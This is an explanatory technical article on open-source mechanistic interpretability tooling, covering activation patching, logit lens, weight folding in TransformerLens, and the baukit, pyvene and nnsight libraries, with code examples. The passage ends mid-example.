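# Open-source software and shared infrastructure for mechanistic interpretability

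## What software for studying model internals has to do

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that tries to explain what a trained neural network computes by reading and changing the numbers inside it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compared the work to trying to turn a compiled program back into readable source code. Researchers work with activations, the internal vectors of numbers that a network computes while processing an input. Few researchers build all the tools they need to access activations. They download models trained by others, open them with code that others maintain, and often look up results already computed and posted online. Most of this shared software targets the transformer, the network design behind current language models.

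### One prompt through a transformer

A tokenizer splits a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early research, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model looks up each token's row in an embedding matrix. In the largest GPT-2, each row is a list of 1,600 numbers. The model then keeps a running vector of that length at each token position, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to.

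A layer has two parts, an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network). Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write the update of the stream $x$ at layer $l$ as

$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \text{Attn}(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{l,\text{mid}})$$

The attention block moves information between positions, using several heads that work in parallel. Each head scores the current position against itself and every earlier one and turns the scores into weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to sum linearly transformed vectors from those positions, and adds the result to the vector at the current position. For example, a head at "in" might fetch information about the landmark from "Tower". The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies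 the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to get the values of its neurons, and multiplies those by a second matrix to get the vector that it adds back.

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the vector at the final position into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities. If "Paris" has the highest score, it is the most likely next token.

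Because each component only ever adds to the stream, the logits are themselves a sum. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write them out as

$$\text{logits} = x^{0}W_U + \sum_{\text{heads}} \text{head output}\cdot W_U + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} \text{MLP output}\cdot W_U$$

so that one can ask how much a single head pushed "Paris" up or down. There is a wrinkle. Transformers also rescale the stream before each block, and again before the unembedding, and the neat sum holds only if one treats that rescaling as a constant.

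### Why ordinary software discards the activations

A program that only has to produce the next word has little need to keep any of this. Once layer 12 has updated the stream, layer 13 needs only the new value. Such programs do keep a cache of certain vectors inside the attention blocks, to save work on the next token. Keeping everything else takes a lot of storage. In a model with 80 layers and a stream 8,192 numbers wide, the stream alone, saved after every layer at two bytes a number, comes to about 1.3 megabytes per token, or 1.3 gigabytes for a prompt of a thousand tokens. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026), which followed activations token by token through generated text, saving them slowed generation substantially, the local runs took several weeks to months, and the stored files came to about 3 terabytes.

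Training software is a partial exception. PyTorch, the open-source library in which researchers write most of these models, saves the intermediate values required to compute gradients (for $x^2$, it saves $x$). These are not necessarily the values a researcher wants to look at, and PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* documents modes that turn this saving off. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) write more generally in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that developers usually optimise machine learning infrastructure for training and not for reverse engineering the resulting model.

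Efficient code never computes some of the interesting values, such as the individual terms in the sum over heads above. Elhage and colleagues show that this sum equals the standard formulation, in which the program joins the heads' intermediate results end to end and multiplies them by one large matrix. That single multiplication is faster, but it doesn't produce each head's contribution separately, so a tool that offers these contributions has to compute them in an extra step.

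Inference engines such as vLLM and SGLang, which run language models fast for many requests at once, are harder still to inspect. According to *Undercurrent* (2026), a paper on reading activations in live services, the engines' extension points expose only the final logits. The engines also mix tokens from different users' requests in one batch, so a tool that captures activations has to work out which request and position each row came from. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) presents a plug-in for vLLM because the standard package doesn't let users read or change internal states.

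Researchers who only need to read activations often get around this by generating the text first, then running the finished text through the model again in a single pass with their own code attached. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), which predicts from activations whether a model will call a tool, used this method, with vLLM generating the text. It works because the activations at each position depend only on the text up to that position. It does not help researchers who want to change the activations while the model is generating text.

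### Four basic operations

Reading an activation means copying it out while the model runs. Researchers then plot it, compare it across prompts, or train a small classifier (a probe) to predict some property from it. Zhang and colleagues warn that a successful probe shows that the activation contains the information, but doesn't show that the model uses it.

Replacing an activation means overwriting it during the run and letting the later layers continue from the new value. Such interventions support causal claims. The new value may be zero or an average over many inputs (ablation), a value from a run on another prompt (activation patching), or the old value plus a chosen direction (steering). An intervention can also depend on an activation from earlier in the same run. *OrigaMI* (2026), a paper on serving systems, gives the example of conditional steering, in which the code tests an activation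 at one layer and, if the test succeeds, adds a direction associated with refusal at a later layer. Software that delivers activations only after the run has finished cannot do this.

Taking a gradient means computing how much some output $F$, say the logit of "Paris", would move for a tiny change in each number of an activation $a$. For a change $\Delta a$ the estimate is

$$F(a + \Delta a) - F(a) \approx \nabla_a F \cdot \Delta a$$

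Estimating effects from gradients takes much less computation than testing each replacement. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers of 32 heads, so testing every head by replacement takes 1,024 runs for a single pair of prompts. One backward pass gives the gradient for all of them. However, the estimate is only local and can be wrong when the real change is large, so Zhang and colleagues recommend using it to draw up a shortlist and then confirming it by replacement.

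Projecting an activation onto the vocabulary, a technique known as the logit lens, means applying the model's last step too early. One takes the stream $h^{l}$ after some middle layer, applies the final rescaling, and multiplies by the unembedding matrix:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h^{l}) = \text{Norm}(h^{l})\,W_U$$

The result is a list of the words the model would favour if it stopped at that layer, and "Paris" may climb the list from layer to layer. The lens needs no training or labelled data. But middle layers need not use the same coordinates as the last one, and *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) cites earlier findings that the lens can be unreliable there. Nonsense at layer 5 may therefore mean only that the lens cannot decode that layer. The paper uses the tuned lens, a variant that learns a small correction for each layer.

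### Replacing an activation with a PyTorch hook

PyTorch builds a network out of modules, which are named blocks of code such as "the MLP of layer 16". A hook is a user's function that runs when the model reaches a chosen module. PyTorch's *Modules* (2026) documents two properties that matter here. Users can attach hooks to modules they did not write, and if the function returns a value, that value takes the place of the module's output for the rest of the computation. The following code saves the output of one MLP on one prompt and inserts it, at the last token, into a run on another:

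```python
saved = {}

def read(module, inputs, output):
    saved["mlp"] = output.detach().clone()

def replace(module, inputs, output):
    new = output.clone()
    new[:, -1] = saved["mlp"][:, -1]   # last token only
    return new

mlp = model.model.layers[16].mlp

handle = mlp.register_forward_hook(read)
model(clean_tokens)
handle.remove()

handle = mlp.register_forward_hook(replace)
logits = model(corrupted_tokens).logits
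handle.remove()
```

Editing a few neuron activations can change a model's output. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) use a hook to set three neurons in layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B to 10, after which the model continues "The truth is the" with "lie".

Researchers need more than PyTorch partly because module names differ between model families. The path `model.model.layers[16].mlp` works for one family, but the same block in GPT-2 has another name. Hooks also run only at module boundaries, so they can't reach values computed in the middle of a module. And a hook stays attached until someone removes it, so a forgotten hook that edits activations will silently alter every later run of that model.

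### A patching experiment in numbers

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe activation patching as three runs. The clean run uses a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activations. The corrupted run uses a similar prompt with a different answer, "The Colosseum is in". The patched run repeats the corrupted prompt with one activation restored from the clean run. The code above carries out the clean and patched runs; the corrupted run is the same call without a hook. Suppose it produced these logits (the numbers are invented):

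| Run | Logit of "Paris" | Logit of "Rome" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 16.0 | 11.0 | +5.0 |
| Corrupted | 10.5 | 13.5 | −3.0 |
| Patched | 12.4 | 12.6 | −0.2 |

The usual score is the share of the lost difference that the patch restores:

$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{-0.2 - (-3.0)}{5.0 - (-3.0)} = \frac{2.8}{8.0} = 0.35$$

A score of zero means the patch had no effect, and one means it fully restored the clean behaviour. Here, patching one MLP output at one position restores 35% of the preference for Paris over Rome. A researcher would now repeat the patched run for every layer and position and plot the scores as a grid.

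The patched model still ranks Rome above Paris, so counting right answers would have shown no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, favour the logit difference for this reason. They also distrust probabilities. If Paris and Rome were the only candidates, the patch's gain of 2.8 in logit difference would raise the probability of Paris from 5% to 45%, but the same gain from a starting difference of +2.2 would raise it only from 90% to 99%. The logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that merely damages the model can lower the logit for "Rome" and so look like a success. Checking the two columns of the table separately helps to catch this. "Paris" rose by 1.9 and "Rome" fell by 0.9, so most of the effect is a real gain for the right answer.

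The value 0.35 is evidence only about what differs between these two prompts. Components that detect English text, or that signal that the answer should be a city, behave alike in both runs, so patching does not reveal them, however important they are. The result also depends on the direction of the patch. Copying clean values into the corrupted run tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted values into the clean run tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can give very different results. If the behaviour needs two heads together, restoring either one alone achieves nothing, but corrupting either one breaks it. If each head is enough by itself, restoring either one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting only one does not break it.

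The choice of corrupted prompt can also change the conclusion. Some researchers add random noise to the subject's embedding instead of substituting another landmark. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of prompts. Noise produced a clear peak of importance around layer 16, which was two to five times as high as the peak under substitution across their settings. They suspect that noise pushes the model into internal states that never occur on real text. A library that offers a ready-made patching function has to set defaults for such choices, and its users may not notice them.

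### How the shared resources depend on each other

Heads and MLPs are convenient units because the code already has names for them, but single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse dictionary is a large set of learned directions, and adding up a few of them closely approximates an activation. The most common kind is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). A feature is one direction in such a dictionary, often labelled with a word or phrase such as "food". A circuit is a set of components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism behind one behaviour.

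All of this infrastructure depends on model weights that outsiders can download. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that commercial interfaces return neither activations nor gradients. None of the four operations is possible without activations, and the logit lens also needs the unembedding matrix. Access libraries, such as TransformerLens and nnsight, save researchers from writing hooks by hand. When a model is too big for a researcher's own hardware, a computing service runs it and accepts experiments over the network. Sparse dictionaries depend on both the weights and an access library, since their makers train them on activations from one place in one model. A dictionary for layer 20 is no use at layer 21 or in a different model. Browsers display the features in those dictionaries so that people can search them without running anything. Benchmarks, which score the methods against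 each other, need a fixed model and often a fixed set of dictionaries.

*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents decide to use tools, combines several of these resources. The study used existing dictionaries to analyze two open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemma 3 27B. It used publicly released SAEs for six layers of GPT-OSS and Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for Gemma models, for four layers of Gemma. Using existing dictionaries saved a great deal of computation but limited the study to models and layers that already had them.

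## TransformerLens and its uniform access to transformer models

TransformerLens is a Python library for reading and changing the activations of many language models through one interface. Neel Nanda wrote it in 2022, after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team, and first called it EasyTransformer. The old name still appears in the library's *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* for people with old code. In the README, Nanda recalls finding plenty of good software for using and training models but very little for studying their internals. He took much of the interface from Garcon, a tool that Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah had built inside Anthropic. He also had small models in mind, and argues that people can work on many important open problems with a small model in an online notebook.

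### One implementation for every model

Versions 1 and 2 of the library centre on HookedTransformer, new code that reproduces a model's computation from its published weights. When a user loads GPT-2, the library downloads the weights from Hugging Face, the website that hosts most open-weight models, rearranges them to fit its layout, and copies them into HookedTransformer. For example, GPT-2's usual code joins the query, key and value matrices together in each layer. The query and key matrices produce the vectors from which a head computes its scores, and the value matrix produces the vectors that the head then averages. HookedTransformer stores these matrices separately and by head. In the smallest GPT-2, the query weights of one layer have the shape 12 × 768 × 64, for 12 heads, a stream of 768 numbers and 64 numbers per head. The query matrix of head 5 is then `W_Q[5]` in any supported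 model, and an analysis written for one model runs on the others.

A hook point in this code is a small module that returns its input unchanged. Nanda placed hook points inside his own attention code, which creates the module boundaries that PyTorch hooks need, and did the same for the other activations that he expected researchers to want. A few of them are shown here with their names before and after version 3.0, the redesign of April 2026:

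| Activation in layer 0 | Original name | Name since 3.0 | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream entering the layer | `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` | `blocks.0.hook_in` | batch, position, stream width |
| Attention weights | `blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern` | same | batch, head, position, position |
| Output of the MLP | `blocks.0.hook_mlp_out` | `blocks.0.mlp.hook_out` | batch, position, stream width |
| Stream leaving the layer | `blocks.0.hook_resid_post` | `blocks.0.hook_out` | batch, position, stream width |

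Users read activations by calling `run_with_cache`, which attaches a saving function to each hook point, runs the prompt, removes the functions, and returns the logits and a cache of activations that users can look up by name. Caching everything takes a lot of memory on long prompts, because the number of attention weights grows with the square of the prompt's length. On 1,000 tokens, the 144 heads of the smallest GPT-2 produce 144 million attention weights, which take up 576 megabytes at four bytes each. The residual stream entering all 12 layers takes up 37 megabytes. To save GPU memory, users can filter which activations to cache by name, store the cache in CPU memory, or stop the run after a chosen layer.

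For interventions they call `run_with_hooks`, which takes a list of pairs, each made of a hook point's name and a function. The function receives the activation, and whatever it returns goes on to the rest of the model. The Eiffel Tower patch, which needed two hooks and two removals in plain PyTorch, becomes:

```python
clean_logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(clean_tokens)

def patch(value, hook):
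    value[:, -1] = cache[hook.name][:, -1]   # last token only
    return value

logits = model.run_with_hooks(
    corrupted_tokens,
    fwd_hooks=[("blocks.16.hook_mlp_out", patch)],
)
```

By default, `run_with_hooks` removes the hook function when the run ends, so forgotten hooks don't affect later runs. Users who want a hook to stay can attach it with `add_hook` and clear it later. The library also accepts backward hooks, which receive gradients.

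TransformerLens leaves some useful values off by default, including each head's separate contribution to the residual stream. A user can turn this on with `set_use_attn_result`, but each head's contribution is as wide as the stream itself, and TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module* warns that the option can easily use up GPU memory. Another option gives the queries, keys and values separate copies of the stream, so that a researcher can patch the input to the queries without changing the input to the keys and values.

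By default, TransformerLens adds a beginning-of-sequence token to the start of each prompt, even for models trained without one, because attention heads tend to attend to the first position when no other token is relevant. Many users make mistakes because of this default, which shifts every other token by one position. Someone who tokenizes a fragment of a prompt without turning it off will patch the wrong position.

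### Rewriting the weights on loading

HookedTransformer also rewrites the weights, by default, to make them easier to analyse. Most of the work concerns LayerNorm, the rescaling step that GPT-2 applies whenever a component reads from the stream. For a vector $x$ of $n$ numbers with mean $\bar{x}$, and leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero,

$$\text{LN}(x) = \hat{x}\odot w + b, \qquad \hat{x} = \frac{x-\bar{x}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}}$$

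where $w$ is a learned scale, $b$ a learned shift, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The next operation is always a linear map with some weights $W$ and bias $c$. *further comments*, the project's notes on the mathematics, shows that the scale and the shift can move into that map:

$$(\hat{x}\odot w + b)\,W + c \;=\; \hat{x}\,(\text{diag}(w)\,W) + (bW + c)$$

Folding only regroups terms, so the output is the same for every input. For example, suppose the input is $x = (1, 3)$, the scale is $(2, 1)$, the shift is $(0, 1)$, and the next layer has weights $(3, 4)$ and no bias. The mean is 2, so the centred vector is $(-1, 1)$, and dividing by the standard deviation, which is 1, leaves it unchanged. Scaling gives $(-2, 1)$, shifting gives $(-2, 2)$, and the next weights give $-6 + 8 = 2$. After folding, the weights are $(2\cdot3,\ 1\cdot4) = (6, 4)$ and the bias is $0\cdot3 + 1\cdot4 = 4$.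 Applied directly to $(-1, 1)$, they give $-6 + 4 + 4 = 2$.

The library then subtracts the mean of the folded weights from each weight. The entries of $\hat{x}$ sum to zero, so subtracting the same number from every weight doesn't change the output. In the example, $(6, 4)$ becomes $(1, -1)$, and the output, $-1 - 1 + 4$, is still 2.

Centring the writing weights applies the same fact to the components that add to the stream. Each row of a writing matrix is a vector in the stream, and the library subtracts from it its own mean:

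$$W'_{ij} = W_{ij} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} W_{ik}$$

It treats the embeddings and the output biases the same way. Every component that later reads the stream first subtracts the stream's mean, so writing $(1, 3)$ has the same effect on later components as writing $(-1, 1)$.

Centring the unembedding matrix $W_U$ subtracts, for each dimension of the stream, the average weight over the whole vocabulary. This lowers all the logits at a position by one common amount $m$, which cancels in the softmax:

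$$\frac{e^{z_i - m}}{\sum_j e^{z_j - m}} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

This step changes the logits but not the probabilities. Another step moves the value biases, constants added to the vectors that a head averages. Attention weights sum to one, so averaging leaves these constants unchanged on every prompt. The library adds their effect to the layer's output bias, $b_O' = b_O + \sum_h b_V^h W_O^h$, so each head's recorded output contains only the information the head took from the text.

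Many newer models, including Llama and Qwen, use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean and has no shift. Folding the scale still works, but centring what goes into the stream does not, because the mean now affects the result. With $x = (1, 3)$ and the folded weights $(6, 4)$, an RMSNorm model computes $18/\sqrt{5} \approx 8.0$. If earlier components had written the centred vector $(-1, 1)$ instead, it would compute $-2$. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, users should therefore disable both shift folding and the centring of the folded weights for RMSNorm. Centring the unembedding remains safe as long as the logits go straight into the softmax. Gemma 2 first applies a tanh function to the logits, so shifting them all by the same amount would change the probabilities.

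In *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm*, Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026) use the centring identity for speed. They constrain the layers before a LayerNorm to produce outputs with zero mean. This makes the centring step redundant, so they can replace LayerNorm with the faster RMSNorm without changing the model's function.

### What the processing does to results

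The rewriting matters most for direct logit attribution, in which a researcher multiplies one component's output by the unembedding matrix to see which words' logits it raises. Suppose a head writes $(-1, 1)$, the final LayerNorm has the scale $(2, 1)$, and the column of the unembedding matrix for "Paris" is $(3, 4)$. The model applies the scale before unembedding, so the folded column is $(6, 4)$. Multiplying by it gives $-6 + 4 = -2$, which means the head lowers the logit for "Paris". The raw column would give $-3 + 4 = 1$, which has the wrong sign.

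The division isn't linear, so folding can't remove it. *further comments* recommends treating it as a constant in most cases, guessing that it mainly helps with numerical stability, but advises more care when a circuit accounts for a good part of the stream's length.

The analyst then gets results in the coordinates of the processed model. The stream vector $(1, 3)$ has length 3.16, but the cache holds $(-1, 1)$, with length 1.41. Single logits can also differ. In the invented patching example, restoring one MLP output raised "Paris" by 1.9 and lowered "Rome" by 0.9. If the average logit over the vocabulary also rose by 0.4 between those two runs, the centred model would report +1.5 and −1.3 for the same patch. The difference between the two words changes by 2.8 in both models. Probabilities, losses and logit differences can therefore be compared across processed and raw models, but stream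 lengths, single logits and saved vectors can't. For instance, if a sparse autoencoder trained on centred activations is run on raw ones, its input will include a component that was absent from its training data.

An experimental option, off by default, also replaces each head's value and output matrices. A head's effect on the stream depends only on the product of these two matrices, and many pairs have the same product. The option uses singular value decomposition to pick a pair with orthogonal rows or columns, in the hope that it will be easier to interpret.

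### Why HookedTransformer fell behind

To run the same analysis on every model, someone first had to rewrite each new architecture inside HookedTransformer. Model developers kept changing the placement of normalisation, the encoding of positions and the structure of the MLPs, and each change needed new code in the shared class that might not match the original. In *TransformerLens 2.0* (2024), the maintainer, Meyer, described missing models as one of the most common complaints he heard. Many people didn't know how to add a model, and those who did had trouble getting the same logits as Hugging Face. He listed several possible remedies, including a plug-in system and a general wrapper around Hugging Face models. He thought it very likely that none of them would be the solution, but the project eventually built the wrapper.

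Version 2 supported only about 200 models, according to a count Meyer later gave on the Manifund grant page *transformerlens bridge funding*. The library circuit-tracer, which computes attribution graphs (diagrams of which features influenced which others on one prompt), originally ran only on HookedTransformer. In January 2026 its developers worked around this limit by adding nnsight as an option, so that users could study models that nobody had ported to TransformerLens.

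### TransformerBridge

Larson (2026) announced the new design in *TransformerLens 3.0* on 17 April. TransformerBridge keeps the Hugging Face code that already runs the model and adds hook points to it, so contributors now write an architecture adapter instead of rewriting the computation. An adapter records where an architecture's code keeps its embedding, attention blocks, MLPs and normalisation, and how to convert them to the library's standard layout. The GPT-2 adapter maps Hugging Face's `transformer.h` to `blocks` and `lm_head` to `unembed`. GPT-2 computes queries, keys and values in one multiplication, and the bridge splits the result so that each has its own hook points.

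Larson said the library covered 48 architectures and 9,000 models at launch, compared with roughly two dozen model families when version 2.0 was released. The library counts a model as supported if an adapter exists for its architecture, even if nobody has tested that model. By September 2026 the project's repository, TransformerLens' *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, advertised more than 15,000 models in over 140 families. In the July update behind that growth, contributors counted 15,585 supported models and had verified 1,109 of them, about 7%. They ran these checks on ordinary processors, which limited them to models of up to about 10 billion parameters. For families that exist only in larger sizes, such as MiniMax-M2, they could test only miniature versions with random weights. Larson had said in April that he was building a tool to have Anthropic's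 Claude draft adapters, and the July commits list Claude Fable 5 as co-author of dozens of them.

Access also varies between models despite the shared interface. Llama 4's attention differs so much from the standard pattern that its adapter leaves the whole attention computation to Hugging Face's code. DeepSeek's compressed attention has no separate hook points for the inputs to the queries, keys and values. RWKV, a recurrent network without ordinary attention, has its own hook point names. Hugging Face's code also controls the loop over layers, so users of the bridge can stop a run at a chosen layer but can't start one there, as they could with HookedTransformer. An analysis that uses only the residual stream should carry over to nearly all these models, but one that examines the components of attention heads may need new code for each family, which HookedTransformer was meant to make unnecessary.

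The change most likely to affect someone's results is that the bridge leaves the weights as Hugging Face supplies them. Users who want the old processing have to request it:

```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
bridge.enable_compatibility_mode()
```

The TransformerLens migration guide covers this prominently, but the code still runs if a user forgets the last line. The old name `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` still returns a stream vector, but in raw coordinates, so direct logit attribution goes wrong in the way shown above.

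Compatibility mode has had its own faults. AFMoE, an architecture from Arcee, normalises each block's output as well as its input before adding the output to the stream, which makes folding unsafe. When contributors tested a real AFMoE model with 6 billion parameters, its loss after folding was 10.87 instead of 2.34, although the checks on raw weights had all passed. They disabled folding for the architecture, so its users must apply the scale themselves. A later review found that compatibility mode crashed on GLM models and silently misarranged some biases in StarCoder2. The July checks had skipped the tests that would have caught these faults. Contributors have since fixed both.

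The renamed hook points matter less, since the old names continue to work throughout version 3. However, the conversion list in TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* gives `attn.hook_out` as the new name for both the attention block's output, $\text{Attn}(x)$, and the stream after that output has been added, $x + \text{Attn}(x)$. Anyone converting old code should check which one the hook returns.

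At launch the bridge also lacked four loading options, including `n_devices`, which splits a model across several GPUs, and `n_ctx`, which sets the maximum input length. Larson explained that Hugging Face has its own way of splitting models and that he had not yet decided how the bridge should use it. By June 2026 the API reference listed `n_devices` and `n_ctx` again, along with Hugging Face's `device_map`. The option to load only a model's first few layers was still missing.

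HookedTransformer still works in version 3, but the maintainers plan to remove it in the next major version. It is already less well tested than the bridge. According to TransformerLens' *Contributing*, a fault in the automated test system has forced the maintainers to set aside HookedTransformer's acceptance tests, so changes to its internals are essentially untested at that level. The safest way to repeat a published experiment is to install the exact version of TransformerLens it used. This is especially true for work from the 1.x period, when the developers sometimes renamed parts of the interface between minor releases. Meyer warns that code written for 1.0 may not run on 1.17.

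## Libraries that intervene on the original model code

TransformerLens started with its own version of every model and began wrapping Hugging Face's code only in 2026. Several other libraries have been wrappers from the start. They leave the original model code in place and add access to its internals. New architectures therefore need no porting, and the computed values match those of the published code, but users have to deal with each model's own module names. The wrappers differ mainly in how users specify an intervention. In baukit they write a function, in pyvene they declare settings, and in nnsight and nnterp they write ordinary code that runs interleaved with the model's own.

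### baukit

David Bau of Northeastern University released baukit in 2022 as a collection of his own PyTorch utilities. Its main tool, `Trace`, attaches a hook to one module and removes it at the end of a Python `with` block. The Eiffel Tower patch from the earlier sections takes two such blocks:

```python
from baukit import Trace

with Trace(model, "model.layers.16.mlp", clone=True) as clean:
    model(clean_tokens)

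def patch(output):
    output[:, -1] = clean.output[:, -1]   # last token only
    return output

with Trace(model, "model.layers.16.mlp", edit_output=patch):
    logits = model(corrupted_tokens).logits
```

*baukit* refers readers to the source code for full details, some of which matter. By default, `Trace` saves a reference to the output instead of a copy, so a later in-place change also alters the saved value unless the user sets `clone=True`. The code in *Utilities for instrumenting a pytorch model* also applies any edit before saving, so a `Trace` that does both returns the edited value. `TraceDict`, which hooks several layers at once, can stop the run early, but only after the last layer in the user's list. If someone lists layer 20 before layer 10, the run ends at layer 10 and layer 20 never runs.

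baukit works on any PyTorch network, and its hook code is short enough to read in one sitting. It is a good choice for a local script that reads one early layer over a large dataset, because `stop=True` skips all the later layers. Larger experiments are harder, since the user has to write every edit function and keep track of the values that pass between runs. As Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out, baukit also has no stored form of an experiment that a user could send to another machine.

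### pyvene

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *pyvene*, make the intervention itself the basic object. The user declares where it acts and what kind it is, and the library builds the hooks:

```python
import pyvene as pv

config = pv.IntervenableConfig({
    "layer": 0,
    "component": "mlp_output",
    "intervention_type": pv.VanillaIntervention})
patcher = pv.IntervenableModel(config, model=gpt2)

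spain = tokenizer("The capital of Spain is", return_tensors="pt")
italy = tokenizer("The capital of Italy is", return_tensors="pt")

outputs = patcher(base=spain, sources=italy,
                  unit_locations={"sources->base": 3})
```

This copies the MLP output at "Italy" over the one at "Spain". Position numbers start at zero, which is easy to get wrong. Wu and colleagues call position 3 the third token in one example and the fourth in another.

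Because the configuration is data, a user can save it and upload the modified model to Hugging Face for others to load. Configurations can also chain several runs. In one example, pyvene copies the stream at "language" from "The language of Spain is" into a run on "The capital of Italy is". It then copies a later activation from that altered run into a run on "The capital of Spain is". The model's top five next words for this last run included "Italian".

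Interventions in pyvene can have parameters of their own, which users train while the model's weights stay fixed. The main example is distributed alignment search, which looks for a direction in the activations that carries one particular variable. With a single direction $r$ of length one, it replaces only the part of the activation that lies along $r$:

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + (r\cdot h_{\text{source}} - r\cdot h_{\text{base}})\,r$$

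Suppose $r = (0.6, 0.8)$, the base activation is $(1, 2)$ and the source activation is $(3, 1)$. Their components along $r$ are 2.2 and 2.6, so swapping the source's component into the base gives the patched activation $(1, 2) + 0.4\,r = (1.24, 2.32)$. Training adjusts $r$ until the swap changes the output in the intended way.

Wu and colleagues tried this on gender in Pythia-6.9B, an open-weight model, with sentences such as "Sarah walked because she". They trained the swap to make the model write "he" after a woman's name, using activations from a sentence with a man's name. The swap worked at relatively few layers and positions, whereas a linear probe predicted the pronoun with 100% accuracy almost everywhere. The test covered only one four-word template and 57 names, but it clearly shows that a probe can find information at places where changing it has little effect.

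pyvene also handles recurrent networks, which call the same module once for every time step. A plain hook would fire at every call. pyvene counts the calls and acts only at the chosen step. Wu and colleagues name computational efficiency as the cost of supporting such complex schemes, and an intervention outside the built-in types needs a new class. pyvene is the better choice for training an intervention or for publishing one in a form that others can load.

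### nnsight and the intervention graph

nnsight comes from the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a project based at Northeastern University that also runs large models for outside researchers. The library works on any PyTorch network. In the paper they presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe an experiment as a second graph that connects to the model's own.

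The model's computation graph is $C = (V, A, E)$. $V$ is the set of values, $A$ the set of operations, and each edge in $E$ leads from a value to an operation that uses it or from an operation to the value it produces. The user's experiment has its own values $V'$ and operations $A'$. Two kinds of edges join the graphs:

$$\text{getters: } G \subseteq V \times A', \qquad \text{setters: } S \subseteq V' \times A$$

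A getter edge carries a value from the model to one of the user's operations, and a setter edge carries a result back. If the user wants to double the MLP output of layer 5, a getter edge carries that output to an operation that multiplies it by two, and a setter edge carries the product to the model's next operation, which uses it instead of the original. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call this joining of the graphs interleaving.

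The combined graph must not contain a cycle. For a getter that reads $v$ and a setter that writes to operation $a$, the paper therefore forbids any path through the model from $a$ to $v$. A user may compute a new value for layer 5 from the output of layer 2, but not a new value for layer 2 from the output of layer 5, because layer 5's output already depends on layer 2's. The rule has to apply to each connected intervention separately. A user can still write to an early layer and read from a late one if the written value does not depend on the value read, as in the three-neuron edit described earlier, which writes to layer 16 and reads the final logits.

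In the version the paper describes, nnsight replaced basic Python operations inside a `with` block, so the user's code recorded a graph instead of computing anything. The model ran when the block ended. Users could store the graph, check its tensor shapes before running it, or send it to a remote server by adding `remote=True`. However, the variables inside the block were placeholders without values, so an ordinary `if` statement could not test them.

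### User code that waits for the model

nnsight later moved to a design in which the user's code handles real tensors. NDIF's *NNsight AI Agent Guide*, as it stood in April 2026, explains the mechanism. When Python reaches the `with` block, nnsight extracts the code inside, compiles it, and starts it in a worker thread, a second line of execution alongside the one running the model. When that code reads a module's `.output`, the thread pauses. The model runs until it reaches the module, where a PyTorch hook delivers the tensor. The model then waits until the user's code requests another value or finishes. Ordinary `if` statements have worked inside a trace since version 0.5.

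The following trace closely matches one in NDIF's *nnsight*, the package page for version 0.8.4, released in November 2026:

```python
from nnsight import TransformersModel

prompt = "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of"
model = TransformersModel("openai-community/gpt2", dispatch=True)

with model.trace(prompt):
    model.transformer.h[0].output[:] = 0
    hidden = model.transformer.h[6].output.save()
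    logits = model.output.logits.save()
```

`TransformersModel` wraps Hugging Face's GPT-2, and `dispatch=True` loads the weights immediately. `model.trace` tokenizes the prompt into ten tokens and starts the run.

The first line inside the block waits for layer 0 to finish, then overwrites its output with zeros. This output is the whole residual stream, so the edit erases all information about the input, including the position information that GPT-2 adds before its first layer. Every position then holds the same vector, so the model should predict the same next token at all ten.

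The next line waits for layer 6, whose output has the shape 1 × 10 × 768 (one prompt, ten tokens, and a stream 768 numbers wide). `.save()` keeps the value after the block ends. Users often forget to call it, and nnsight then discards the tensor. The last line waits for the end of the run and saves the logits.

Older examples use `.output[0]` where this one uses `.output`, because GPT-2's layers used to return a tuple with the residual stream as its first item. The layers now return a plain tensor, so `[0]` selects the first prompt in the batch.

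Now suppose the user swaps two lines:

```python
with model.trace(prompt):
    hidden = model.transformer.h[6].output.save()
    model.transformer.h[0].output[:] = 0      # too late
```

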